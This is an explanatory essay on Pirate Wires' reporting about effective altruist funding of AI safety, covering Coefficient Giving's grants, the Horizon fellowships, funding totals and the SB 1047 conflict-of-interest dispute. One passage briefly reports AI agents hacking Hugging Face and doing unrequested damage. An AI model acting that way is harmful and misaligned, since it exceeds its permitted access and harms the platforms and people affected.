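# Pirate Wires on AI safety funding and the "doomer lobby"

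## Pirate Wires, the funders and the dispute between them

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture from a standpoint friendly to the technology industry. Since late 2023 it has published articles about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour of work. It is particularly interested in the money that some of the movement's donors give to AI safety, research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Much of that money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

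Critics of this funding tend to conflate three charges. The mildest is a funding tie, which is a documented grant from one body to another. A conflict of interest is more serious because it means that someone's private gain could influence a judgment they make for others, whether or not it does. Regulatory capture means regulation that serves a private interest instead of the public. A published list of grants is enough to establish a funding tie but not capture, because a grant alone does not show that the funder controls what the recipient argues for.

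Parts of the Trump administration are on Pirate Wires' side of the dispute. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Department of War was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Opponents of AI regulation use "doomers" as an insult for its supporters, and "doomer lobby" for the groups that press for new rules.

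The funders see themselves as filling a gap. Alexander Berger, who has run Coefficient Giving since 2023, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

### Pirate Wires and Founders Fund

Mike Solana, a conservative commentator, founded Pirate Wires in 2020. According to the Wikipedia article *Pirate Wires*, he began with a podcast called *Problematic* that March and started the newsletter soon afterwards. Peter Thiel and Founders Fund, the venture capital firm he leads, provided early funding. Solana is editor-in-chief, and the March 2026 version of the article also lists him as a vice-president of Founders Fund. Pirate Wires now has several editors and more than 100,000 subscribers.

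Pirate Wires mixes news, interviews with technology figures and opinion columns, and the tone of the columns often carries over into the reporting. In a 2024 Business Insider article excerpted by Longreads, Zoë Bernard listed its regular targets, including Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes and San Francisco's liberal politicians. She cited the headline "How San Francisco's DEI Industrial Complex Works". The outlet's coverage of effective altruism seems to follow the same pattern, in which a writer traces the institutions behind a cause the outlet already dislikes. This is a legitimate kind of journalism, but it gives the writer a reason to stop looking once they have found connections.

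The outlet's record on other subjects is uneven. After Pirate Wires alleged that a network of pro-Palestinian users was manipulating Reddit, Reddit investigated and reported no evidence of manipulation on that scale. To its credit, when Pirate Wires ran a damaging story about the betting company Kalshi in December 2024, it disclosed that Kalshi's rival Polymarket was one of its advertisers.

Founders Fund has a lot of money in companies with a stake in AI, including the rocket company SpaceX. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* reports that SpaceX bought the AI coding tool Cursor. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), in *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了* ("If SpaceX had failed, this fund would not exist"), put Founders Fund's holding in SpaceX at about 3% in June 2026, just before SpaceX listed its shares. The firm had paid roughly $600 million for the holding over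 almost twenty years, and at the planned price of $135 a share it would be worth more than $50 billion. In July 2026 Founders Fund also took on Ryan Beiermeister, a former vice-president at OpenAI, as a partner. Her stated interests include AI infrastructure and AI agents, according to *OpenAI前高管加盟Founders Fund 看好AI国防投资* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

Solana's employer stands to gain or lose from how governments regulate AI, so the questions Pirate Wires asks about AI safety groups also apply to Pirate Wires. In October 2024, Christopher Beam of The Atlantic suggested that Silicon Valley money might influence the outlet too much. Solana replied that it is fully independent. Pirate Wires took early money from Founders Fund, and Solana's two jobs arguably create a conflict of interest whenever the outlet covers a rule that would cost the firm's companies money.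 Neither fact shows that Founders Fund ever shaped an article. The distinction between a financial tie and evidence of influence should apply equally to Solana and to Moskovitz's grantees.

### Why effective altruists fund AI safety

Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini describe the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar.

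Some donors fund AI safety because of the same arithmetic. Suppose there is some chance that advanced AI will kill everyone alive, about eight billion people. A grant that lowered that chance by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation (eight billion times one in a million), and more if the donor also counts future generations. Effective altruists also prefer causes that other donors ignore, because the next dollar should go further there, and a decade ago hardly anyone funded AI safety. Berger told Smith that the reasoning at the time was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

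The weak point in the calculation is the probability. Nobody can measure the chance that a future technology will kill everyone, let alone how much one grant reduces it. Because the stakes are so large, a slightly generous guess will favour almost any grant. Solana's objection is ruder and mostly about psychology. He thinks fear of a hostile AI has become a religion for atheists. Berger replies that events have made the early bets look prescient. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient helped start and still funds, to analyse the breach. The incident is decent evidence that AI agents can do serious damage nobody asked for, and that companies need outside investigators when they do. It is much weaker evidence about the odds of extinction, which the original calculation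 depended on.

Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the movement isn't simply opposed to the AI industry. They are drawn by what AI could do for people as well as by the danger. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% of the movement's members leaned left and their average age was 32, which helps explain why the movement is an easy target for a conservative administration.

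### How the money reaches a grantee

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's staff choose fields to work in, look for organisations, vet them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Smith dates the operation to 2011, when it was called GiveWell Labs. It has given away $7 billion since then, most of it from the couple's fortune, and in September was on course to give $2 billion in 2026. Global health and farm animal welfare are large parts of its work alongside AI.

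Moskovitz and Tuna supply the money, but people they did not individually pick for the purpose make most of the decisions about where it goes. This complicates any claim that Moskovitz "funds" a particular group. The couple still have the final say. In 2024 Good Ventures pulled out of a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy had to apologise to the groups that lost support.

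Some grantees depend heavily on this arrangement. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Berger said that the infrastructure Redwood represents "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He meant this as a point in philanthropy's favour, but a critic can reasonably read it as an admission of leverage, since an organisation that exists because of one funder has good reason to keep that funder happy, even if the funder never asks for anything.

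In 2024 a Pirate Wires article on the AI company Gray Swan called Open Philanthropy effective altruism's "philanthropy arm", which is about half right. Berger acknowledges that Coefficient pays for much of the movement's infrastructure and that the movement's central goal is close to Coefficient's own. But he also says the label carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. The word "arm" also implies that the movement directs the funder, when two donors provide the money and make the final decisions.

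Those two donors may soon matter less. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and many of their staff and founders have promised part of their wealth to charity. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If that money arrives, a growing share of AI safety funding will come from people who got rich from an AI company and may still hold its shares. Questions about conflicts of interest would then be harder to dismiss than they are for a fortune that began with Facebook.

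### Charities and lobbying groups

US tax law limits how grantees can use the money. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can get a tax deduction, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a numerical test instead. Their lobbying limit is then 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year could spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying.

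Lobbying has a narrow legal meaning here, roughly an attempt to influence specific legislation, which excludes much of what people loosely call influence in Washington. A charity can publish research on the dangers of AI, train future officials or brief a congressional office on how language models work, and usually none of this counts toward its lobbying limit.

A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit and may take part in elections, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and it generally does not have to name them publicly. Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, is a 501(c)(4) organisation. It set out to raise at least $50 million, according to a report excerpted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

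Advocates often run both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group, which has more freedom to lobby. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity, has a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that its founders wanted a vehicle for "more direct policy work", which he said charities "aren't able to do", although charities can do a limited amount. Charities are also the best-documented part of the network, because private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, while a 501(c)(4) group can keep its donors private.

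### What Pirate Wires has published

These are the main articles that bear on the subject, with the kind of piece each one is:

- Late November 2023, opinion: Solana, in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, blamed the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a "decel cult" of effective altruists on the company's board.
- 17 July 2024, explainer: *California’s Controversial AI Bill: A Cheat Sheet* introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and predicted that it would pass the legislature easily.
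- 19 July 2024, reporting with an argued conclusion: Pirate Wires (2024) raised a possible conflict of interest for Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS and co-founded Gray Swan.
- 10 July 2026, news: Pirate Wires (2026) reported a $160 million commitment from Coefficient to Resolution, a new AI safety nonprofit.
- 30 July 2026, opinion: "Misanthropic Altruism", which first ran in the magazine Compact, attacked the movement's philosophy and its growing wealth.
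- 13 August 2026, reported feature: "Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers" described how fortunes from AI companies may flow to Coefficient and to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker.

Pirate Wires' tone varies more than its reputation suggests. The Resolution report is close to a plain business story, except that its headline puts "AI Safety" in quotation marks. By contrast, an undated piece in the site's list of recent posts mocks the sex lives of Bay Area people who expect AI to kill everyone.

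Solana first brought funding into the argument in his 2023 column, where his reasoning is weaker than his confident tone suggests. He wrote that two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were "both wed to Open Philanthropy", and that Moskovitz, who financed Open Philanthropy, was also a major investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The affiliations he listed were the two women's seats on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and McCauley's seat on the board of an effective altruist charity. He acknowledged that the link to Anthropic looked tenuous. A few paragraphs later he gave a different explanation for the board's behaviour, saying that with "no economic incentive in play", its members were chasing status among fellow believers.

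The two explanations conflict, because Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic do not explain what the board members did if they had no financial motive. To show that the shares mattered, Solana needed to explain how Toner or McCauley served Moskovitz's interest or their own, and he offered only Toner's public praise for Anthropic. The Gray Swan article, eight months later, had a more definite target, a named man with his own company and a bill that might bring it customers.

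## What the grants show about influence

Solana wrote that two OpenAI board members were "wed to Open Philanthropy", which combines three claims: that Open Philanthropy funded groups they belonged to, that it chose those groups because it shared their aims, and that the money gave it a say in what they did. Critics who follow grants around Washington often combine these claims too, but each needs its own evidence.

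A grant record is enough to show funding, such as the $5.2 million that Open Philanthropy gave CAIS in late 2022. To show shared aims, a critic needs the funder's selection criteria or its stated reasons for the grant, and ideally some idea of whom it turned down. Nearly every foundation backs people it agrees with, so shared aims alone aren't much of an accusation. It is much harder to show that the funder directs a grantee's work. Good evidence would be grant terms that restrict what the grantee publishes, drafts sent to the funder for approval, a position that changed after the money arrived, or a grantee who lost funding after disagreeing. Grantees who contradict the funder in public and keep their grants would be evidence against it.

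A funder can also shape a debate without directing anyone. If it pays the salaries of thirty people who already agree with it, one side of the debate gains thirty full-time advocates, even though each can honestly say that nobody told them what to think.

### The Resolution grant

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million to it, and both organizations announced the funding. According to Resolution, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Pirate Wires put the total commitment at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI started as a nonprofit.

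Resolution and Coefficient Giving also clearly share aims. Resolution believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within a few years, and that safety research is falling behind. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives much the same reasons for urgency in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

There is little sign that Coefficient directs Resolution's research. The published grant conditions concern staff and computers, and Resolution says it will either make progress or find "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". A funder that wanted a particular answer would presumably not advertise both outcomes. But Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution expects to need more money later, so it depends on Coefficient much as Redwood does.

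Coefficient Giving openly influences how big its grantees get. Its staff encourage them to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and it considers helping to create organisations it thinks should exist part of its job. It also makes decisions quickly. It confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and took 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The speed leaves little time to negotiate what a grantee may say, but having so few approvers means that very few people decide which organisations in the field grow.

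### The Horizon fellowships

Grants to technical research labs raise few questions about political influence, because the labs hold no elected office and write no laws. Grants for policy fellowships, which pay or train people to work temporarily in a government office, Congress or a think tank, are more sensitive. Politico and the Washington Examiner, not Pirate Wires, published the best-known reporting on who funds these fellowships.

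In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows. By the time the article appeared, Horizon had more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to the Senate majority leader on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

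The arrangement is legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He described this as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. But a philanthropic funder, not the industry itself, paid these fellows, and its link to the industry consists largely of personal ties and Moskovitz's investments.

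Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even in the early period when Horizon's founders worked for it as consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said Horizon doesn't steer fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. He didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

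A Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates these denials. It described the fellowship as open to people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", and said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The two statements are compatible, because someone can be interested in a risk and still think it overblown. But a funder that helps write the description of a suitable candidate has some part in selection, even if it never reads an application. The document is decent evidence of selection for shared aims, but weak evidence of anything stronger.

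The fellows' work varied a lot. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip-making and research. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, while Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Open Philanthropy's website had told applicants to expect to help with "drafting legislation", so closeness to lawmaking was a selling point of the programme.

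Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on one policy, export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour keeping such chips from China. Horizon's profiles described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another fellow studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of top chips ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped write it.

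The Banks case is the closest the fellowship reporting comes to linking a grant to a bill, but it falls well short of showing influence. National security hawks want export controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator could easily have backed the bill without a fellow's help. To show influence, a reporter would need drafts, emails or a colleague's account of what the fellow contributed. Showing that the funder directed the work would also require evidence that Horizon or Open Philanthropy asked for it. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to Horizon added that some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation, which would count against the claim that the programme turns out people with a single message.

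Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original sum, and millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy technology donors. Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation by a group that advises donors, counted more than 50 placements and found that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The evaluators spoke to fellows and people around Washington, and stress how little technical knowledge the government has. This record of placements also supports the critics' view that the programme matters, because people who start on a donor's money often end up with permanent government jobs. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board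 of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where such fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a separate foundation. The comparison is a good one, and the case for disclosure holds even if funders never instruct fellows.

Politico also found a suggestive coincidence at RAND, a large think tank. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That same month Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI developers, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He marked it "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that its rules stop any funder from influencing its conclusions and that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was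 unfinished. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who could spend the grant as he saw fit, were both already well-known effective altruists. They saw the problem much as Open Philanthropy did, so it had no need to direct them.

### Counting the money

Other critics start from the size of the movement's budget instead of any single grant. "Misanthropic Altruism", the Compact essay that Pirate Wires republished, states that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. It predicts much more, because Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth and the company matches its employees' donations. A later Pirate Wires article estimated that share sales by AI companies could lead to well over $100 billion in philanthropic money. Anthropic's sale has since begun, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism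 Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). But pledged money isn't yet a grant, and the donors can still choose where it goes.

The essay's main complaint about effective altruism is moral. It argues that loving your daughter more than a stranger abroad is natural and right, because human obligations come from particular lives and places. It says effective altruism treats that preference as a defect and gives every sentient being the same claim, wherever and whenever it lives. The essay concludes that a movement with this outlook can't see what makes a civilisation worth preserving and would end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity".

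The point about special obligations is serious, and many philosophers who dislike utilitarianism would agree with it, but it is less clear that the point counts against giving money away. A parent can put their own child first and still think the tenth of their income they donate should go where it helps most. According to The Next Web, Berger's answer on America is that the country matters and Coefficient does fund work there, but that other donors already serve it comparatively well. Jacobin makes the opposite criticism, that the movement cares too little about strangers, because so much of its money now pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for other effective altruists. A donor's philosophy helps explain which grants it makes, but it doesn't show that the donor controls the people it funds.

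The $1.25 billion figure may come from the EA Grants Database, a website that collects the published grants of major effective altruist funders. Its creator announced it in February (Foerster, 2026, *EA Grants Database*). Within a day, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient grants after September, and Foerster fixed the problem. Totals like this depend on which grants funders have published and when someone last collected them.

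Jacobin used the same database to estimate that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million Coefficient spent in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", most of it to AI safety. Coefficient says it gave $65 million for biosecurity that year, which would leave about $425 million for AI, or about a third of the essay's $1.25 billion. Other grantmakers would probably not add much. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counted more organisations and reached about $2 billion for the year, with roughly half going to global health and 30% to all catastrophic risks together. GiveWell, the second-largest source of money in that count, gave everything to global health. Its grants to programmes outside its list of top charities alone came to $309 million (GiveWell, 2026), not far short of the $351 million that Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security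 and training people for the field. The $1.25 billion is therefore a plausible estimate of the movement's total giving, but a bad estimate of the "doomer lobby's" funding.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has tried to total the AI funding alone. She earlier counted more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors to hundreds of groups. Fortune reported that Sacks cited that figure as proof that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion, including about $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving.

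Coefficient's funding total depends heavily on whether it includes forecasts. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, or $519 million over the two years. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Including that forecast nearly triples the total to more than $1.5 billion, about two-thirds of which is an estimate for an unfinished year.

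Commitments also exceed spending. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For Resolution, the total is $160 million counting all promises, $108 million counting only firm ones, and much less counting only money already spent.

Money that passes through an intermediary can be counted twice. Open Philanthropy once gave $4.9 million to Effective Altruism Funds, which passes donations on to smaller projects. If a researcher counts both that grant and the smaller grants it paid for, the total is $9.8 million, although the projects received only $4.9 million. Part of Resolution's base grant is also for regranting. The same money can be counted twice when a list includes both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy usually recommends the grants that Good Ventures pays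 for. Moore avoided a similar double count by leaving Coefficient's money out of GiveWell's total.

Weiss-Blatt's total could still be right. It could cover earlier years, and Coefficient's figures for technical work and training don't mention policy grants, which her readers care about most. But because the total combines past grants, transfers between funders and forecasts, it doesn't measure what AI safety groups have spent, let alone what they have spent on lobbying. Sacks's conclusion needs separate evidence that people distrust AI because of what these groups did.

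### What the funder turns down

Some of the sharpest complaints about Open Philanthropy's influence come from inside the AI safety community, and they are nearly the opposite of the charge that it funds alarmism. After Good Ventures dropped several causes in 2024, these critics complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the AI companies. One said it had held back people who wanted to explain the danger to policymakers in plain terms, apparently because it thought they were too inexperienced. Another said it avoided anything even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics, and that grantees learned to avoid saying anything strange or controversial. On this account, Open Philanthropy doesn't give grantees orders, but groups that don't adapt to its preferences get less money.

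If that's right, no grant agreement would reveal this kind of direction. The evidence is mostly testimony from people with their own disappointments, and the critic who described the hints admitted to speculating. That critic also guessed, very tentatively, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Redwood received its $36 million grant in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. The guess may have been fair at the time, since funders change their minds, but the episode suggests that outsiders are not very good at inferring a funder's intentions from what it doesn't say.

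Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, replied to complaints of this kind around the end of 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines most of the projects it sees, often because another funder would suit them better, and that outsiders who guess at its reasons are usually wrong. He said most of its AI money had gone to training people and to basic research. His team spent almost no time arguing for particular policies and funded many groups that disagreed with one another, sometimes wanting opposite laws. It had funded hundreds of people who rejected some basic premise of its work, including people who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He also said that its grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed.

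Muehlhauser had an interest in giving this account, but outsiders can check much of it because grantees publish their views. The range of disagreement he describes would be hard to maintain if Open Philanthropy dictated their positions. That disagreement doesn't rule out a narrower limit on what grantees can do, and he confirmed one when readers pressed him. Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy and much looser than the critics claimed. He added that Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work with Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and that his team sent conservative projects to other donors. He thought there was more money available for such projects than good projects to spend it on. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could run them, partly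 because of choices it and Good Ventures had already made.

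## The conflict-of-interest charge over California's SB 1047

On 19 July 2024, three days after the AI security company Gray Swan announced its public launch, Pirate Wires published its most specific accusation against anyone in AI safety. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, argued that Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, could profit from a law he had helped create. A second copy of the article is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because it describes testimony Hendrycks gave on 2 July.

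The headline is firmer than the article, which claims only that there "could be" a significant conflict. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. CAIS had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy.
2. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 and "in all but name" wrote it.
3. The bill required outside audits of the largest AI models.
4. Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, whose tools could help AI companies comply.
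5. So Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create, and could gain power over the industry if Gray Swan's tools came to define what counts as safe.

Open Philanthropy's funding of CAIS is the least relevant part of the conflict-of-interest charge. Nobody disputes the funding, about half of which came from a $5.2 million grant in late 2022. But Gorrell doesn't allege that Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz owned any of Gray Swan, so the grants gave neither of them a financial interest in the bill. Hendrycks's position would have been the same if someone else had funded CAIS.

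### Who wrote the bill

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help a legislator develop and promote it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive group Economic Security California Action.

The evidence that the Action Fund "wrote" the bill comes mainly from the May 2024 podcast interview with its policy counsel, Nathan Calvin. As Pirate Wires quoted him, Calvin said Wiener announced his intention to legislate in mid-2023, then approached the sponsors for help fleshing out the idea. Calvin said the Action Fund gave technical advice, but "ultimately Wiener and his staff made the final call" on what went into the bill. Gorrell set this aside as possibly a matter of semantics.

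Whoever drafts a technical bill has a lot of influence over it, especially if the legislator isn't a specialist. But a senator who can strike out any clause is a real check on a drafter with something to gain. Calvin had an obvious reason to play down his group's role, and other accounts make it sound substantial. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation close to effective altruism, introduced him on its podcast as someone who had "helped shape" the bill. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" it.

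The claim "wrote the bill" still goes too far. Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, traced one large part of it, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to the Economic Security group. His account, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relied on anonymous sources. Legislators also amended the text ten times, eight of them before the Pirate Wires article appeared, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

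One of those amendments counts against the theory that CAIS used the bill to create a market for itself. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed compulsory third-party audits among its own proposed amendments in *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's analysis doesn't show who first suggested the audits, and the sponsors may well have been involved. But attributing the requirement to CAIS would take more evidence than the Action Fund's general role as a sponsor.

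The bill changed again in August. Sanjana Friedman had written in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Pirate Wires' July explainer, that significant further changes were unlikely. Anthropic then asked for amendments, and Wiener's office, the sponsors and committee staff adopted many of them. Calvin said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that the bill no longer created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, or required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Friedman had specifically criticized both provisions.

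Pirate Wires also had to revise its account of how CAIS and Wiener came to work together. In the podcast, Calvin said that CAIS had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch. After publication, he told Pirate Wires that CAIS had created it after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires then wrote in an editor's note that Wiener had contacted CAIS, CAIS had set up the Action Fund, and Wiener had then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. This doesn't quite match Calvin's statement, which put the request to co-sponsor before the Action Fund existed.

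Wiener made the first move in both versions, which matters more than the order of events. That makes it less likely that a charity sought out a senator to create business for its director's company. Astral Codex Ten complicates this a little, because Alexander recalls that an ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator some months before the senator took up the issue. So people worried about AI did lobby Wiener informally, but nothing in the story connects that conversation to CAIS or Gray Swan.

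### What the audits covered

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the 3 July version of the bill, which was current when the article appeared. From 1 January 2028, the developer of a "covered model" would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was complying with the bill's safety rules. The auditor's report would have had to assess what the developer had done to comply, identify any breaches, recommend improvements and examine the developer's internal controls.

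A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, or a substantially retrained version of such a model. No model had reached that size yet. Friedman put the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half the threshold, and expected several models to pass it within a year or so because the computing power used in training was growing four- or fivefold annually. She also wrote that the Frontier Model Division could alter the thresholds as it saw fit from 2027. It could change the number of operations, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only new legislation could change the $100 million floor. Only a few very rich companies would have needed audits.

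Gorrell described the audits as assessing the models' "safety and potential harms". Hendrycks had disputed this kind of description on X two days earlier, when other critics were already accusing him of a conflict. He compared the audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC, which asks "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and contrasted them with audits of whether the testing was good enough. Friedman had similarly described the SB 1047 audits as "compliance checks".

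The July text mostly supports Hendrycks's distinction, though it was less clear-cut than he made it sound. One of the rules that the auditor had to check required developers to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. It's hard to see how an auditor could confirm that a company had obeyed that rule without forming some opinion on whether its tests were any good.

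The other editor's note at Pirate Wires corrects the article's claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors. The claim probably came from the June text of the bill, which required auditors to have accreditation from the division. The 3 July amendments, which CalMatters shows line by line, removed the accreditation scheme and left the division to publish guidance on how to conduct an audit.

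That correction removes more of the argument than the note suggests. If a state agency approves auditors, a company whose co-founder helped design the system might hope to be one of the few on the list. Without the list, a developer can hire any auditor it likes. Pirate Wires corrected the sentence but kept the conclusion that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" by setting standards for the industry. Under the July text, the division was mainly responsible for setting standards, and developers also had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Gray Swan could have influenced both bodies if its tools became popular enough, but so could any other successful testing company.

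### What Gray Swan could have sold

Hendrycks also wrote that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits, and that "as an advisor" he wasn't involved in any such effort. Gorrell called his posts "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst" and made two complaints about them. One was that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". This complaint is fair, because the post didn't mention that he co-founded the company, and an adviser without shares would have had much less to gain. The other was that Hendrycks had denied only a plan to do audits and not the possibility. That seems unfair, since nobody can promise much else about what a new company will do.

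The better argument in the article accepts that Gray Swan would not be the auditor. A firm like PwC would need data about how a model behaved, and a tool like Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, could collect it. Similarly, a company that sells accounting software audits nobody, but it benefits from a law that makes more businesses keep books fit for an audit.

SB 1047 would have had a similar effect. The July text required developers to specify their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, which would be $10 million if the computing power had cost $100 million. A company facing that penalty would have good reason to pay for testing tools, whoever did the audit.

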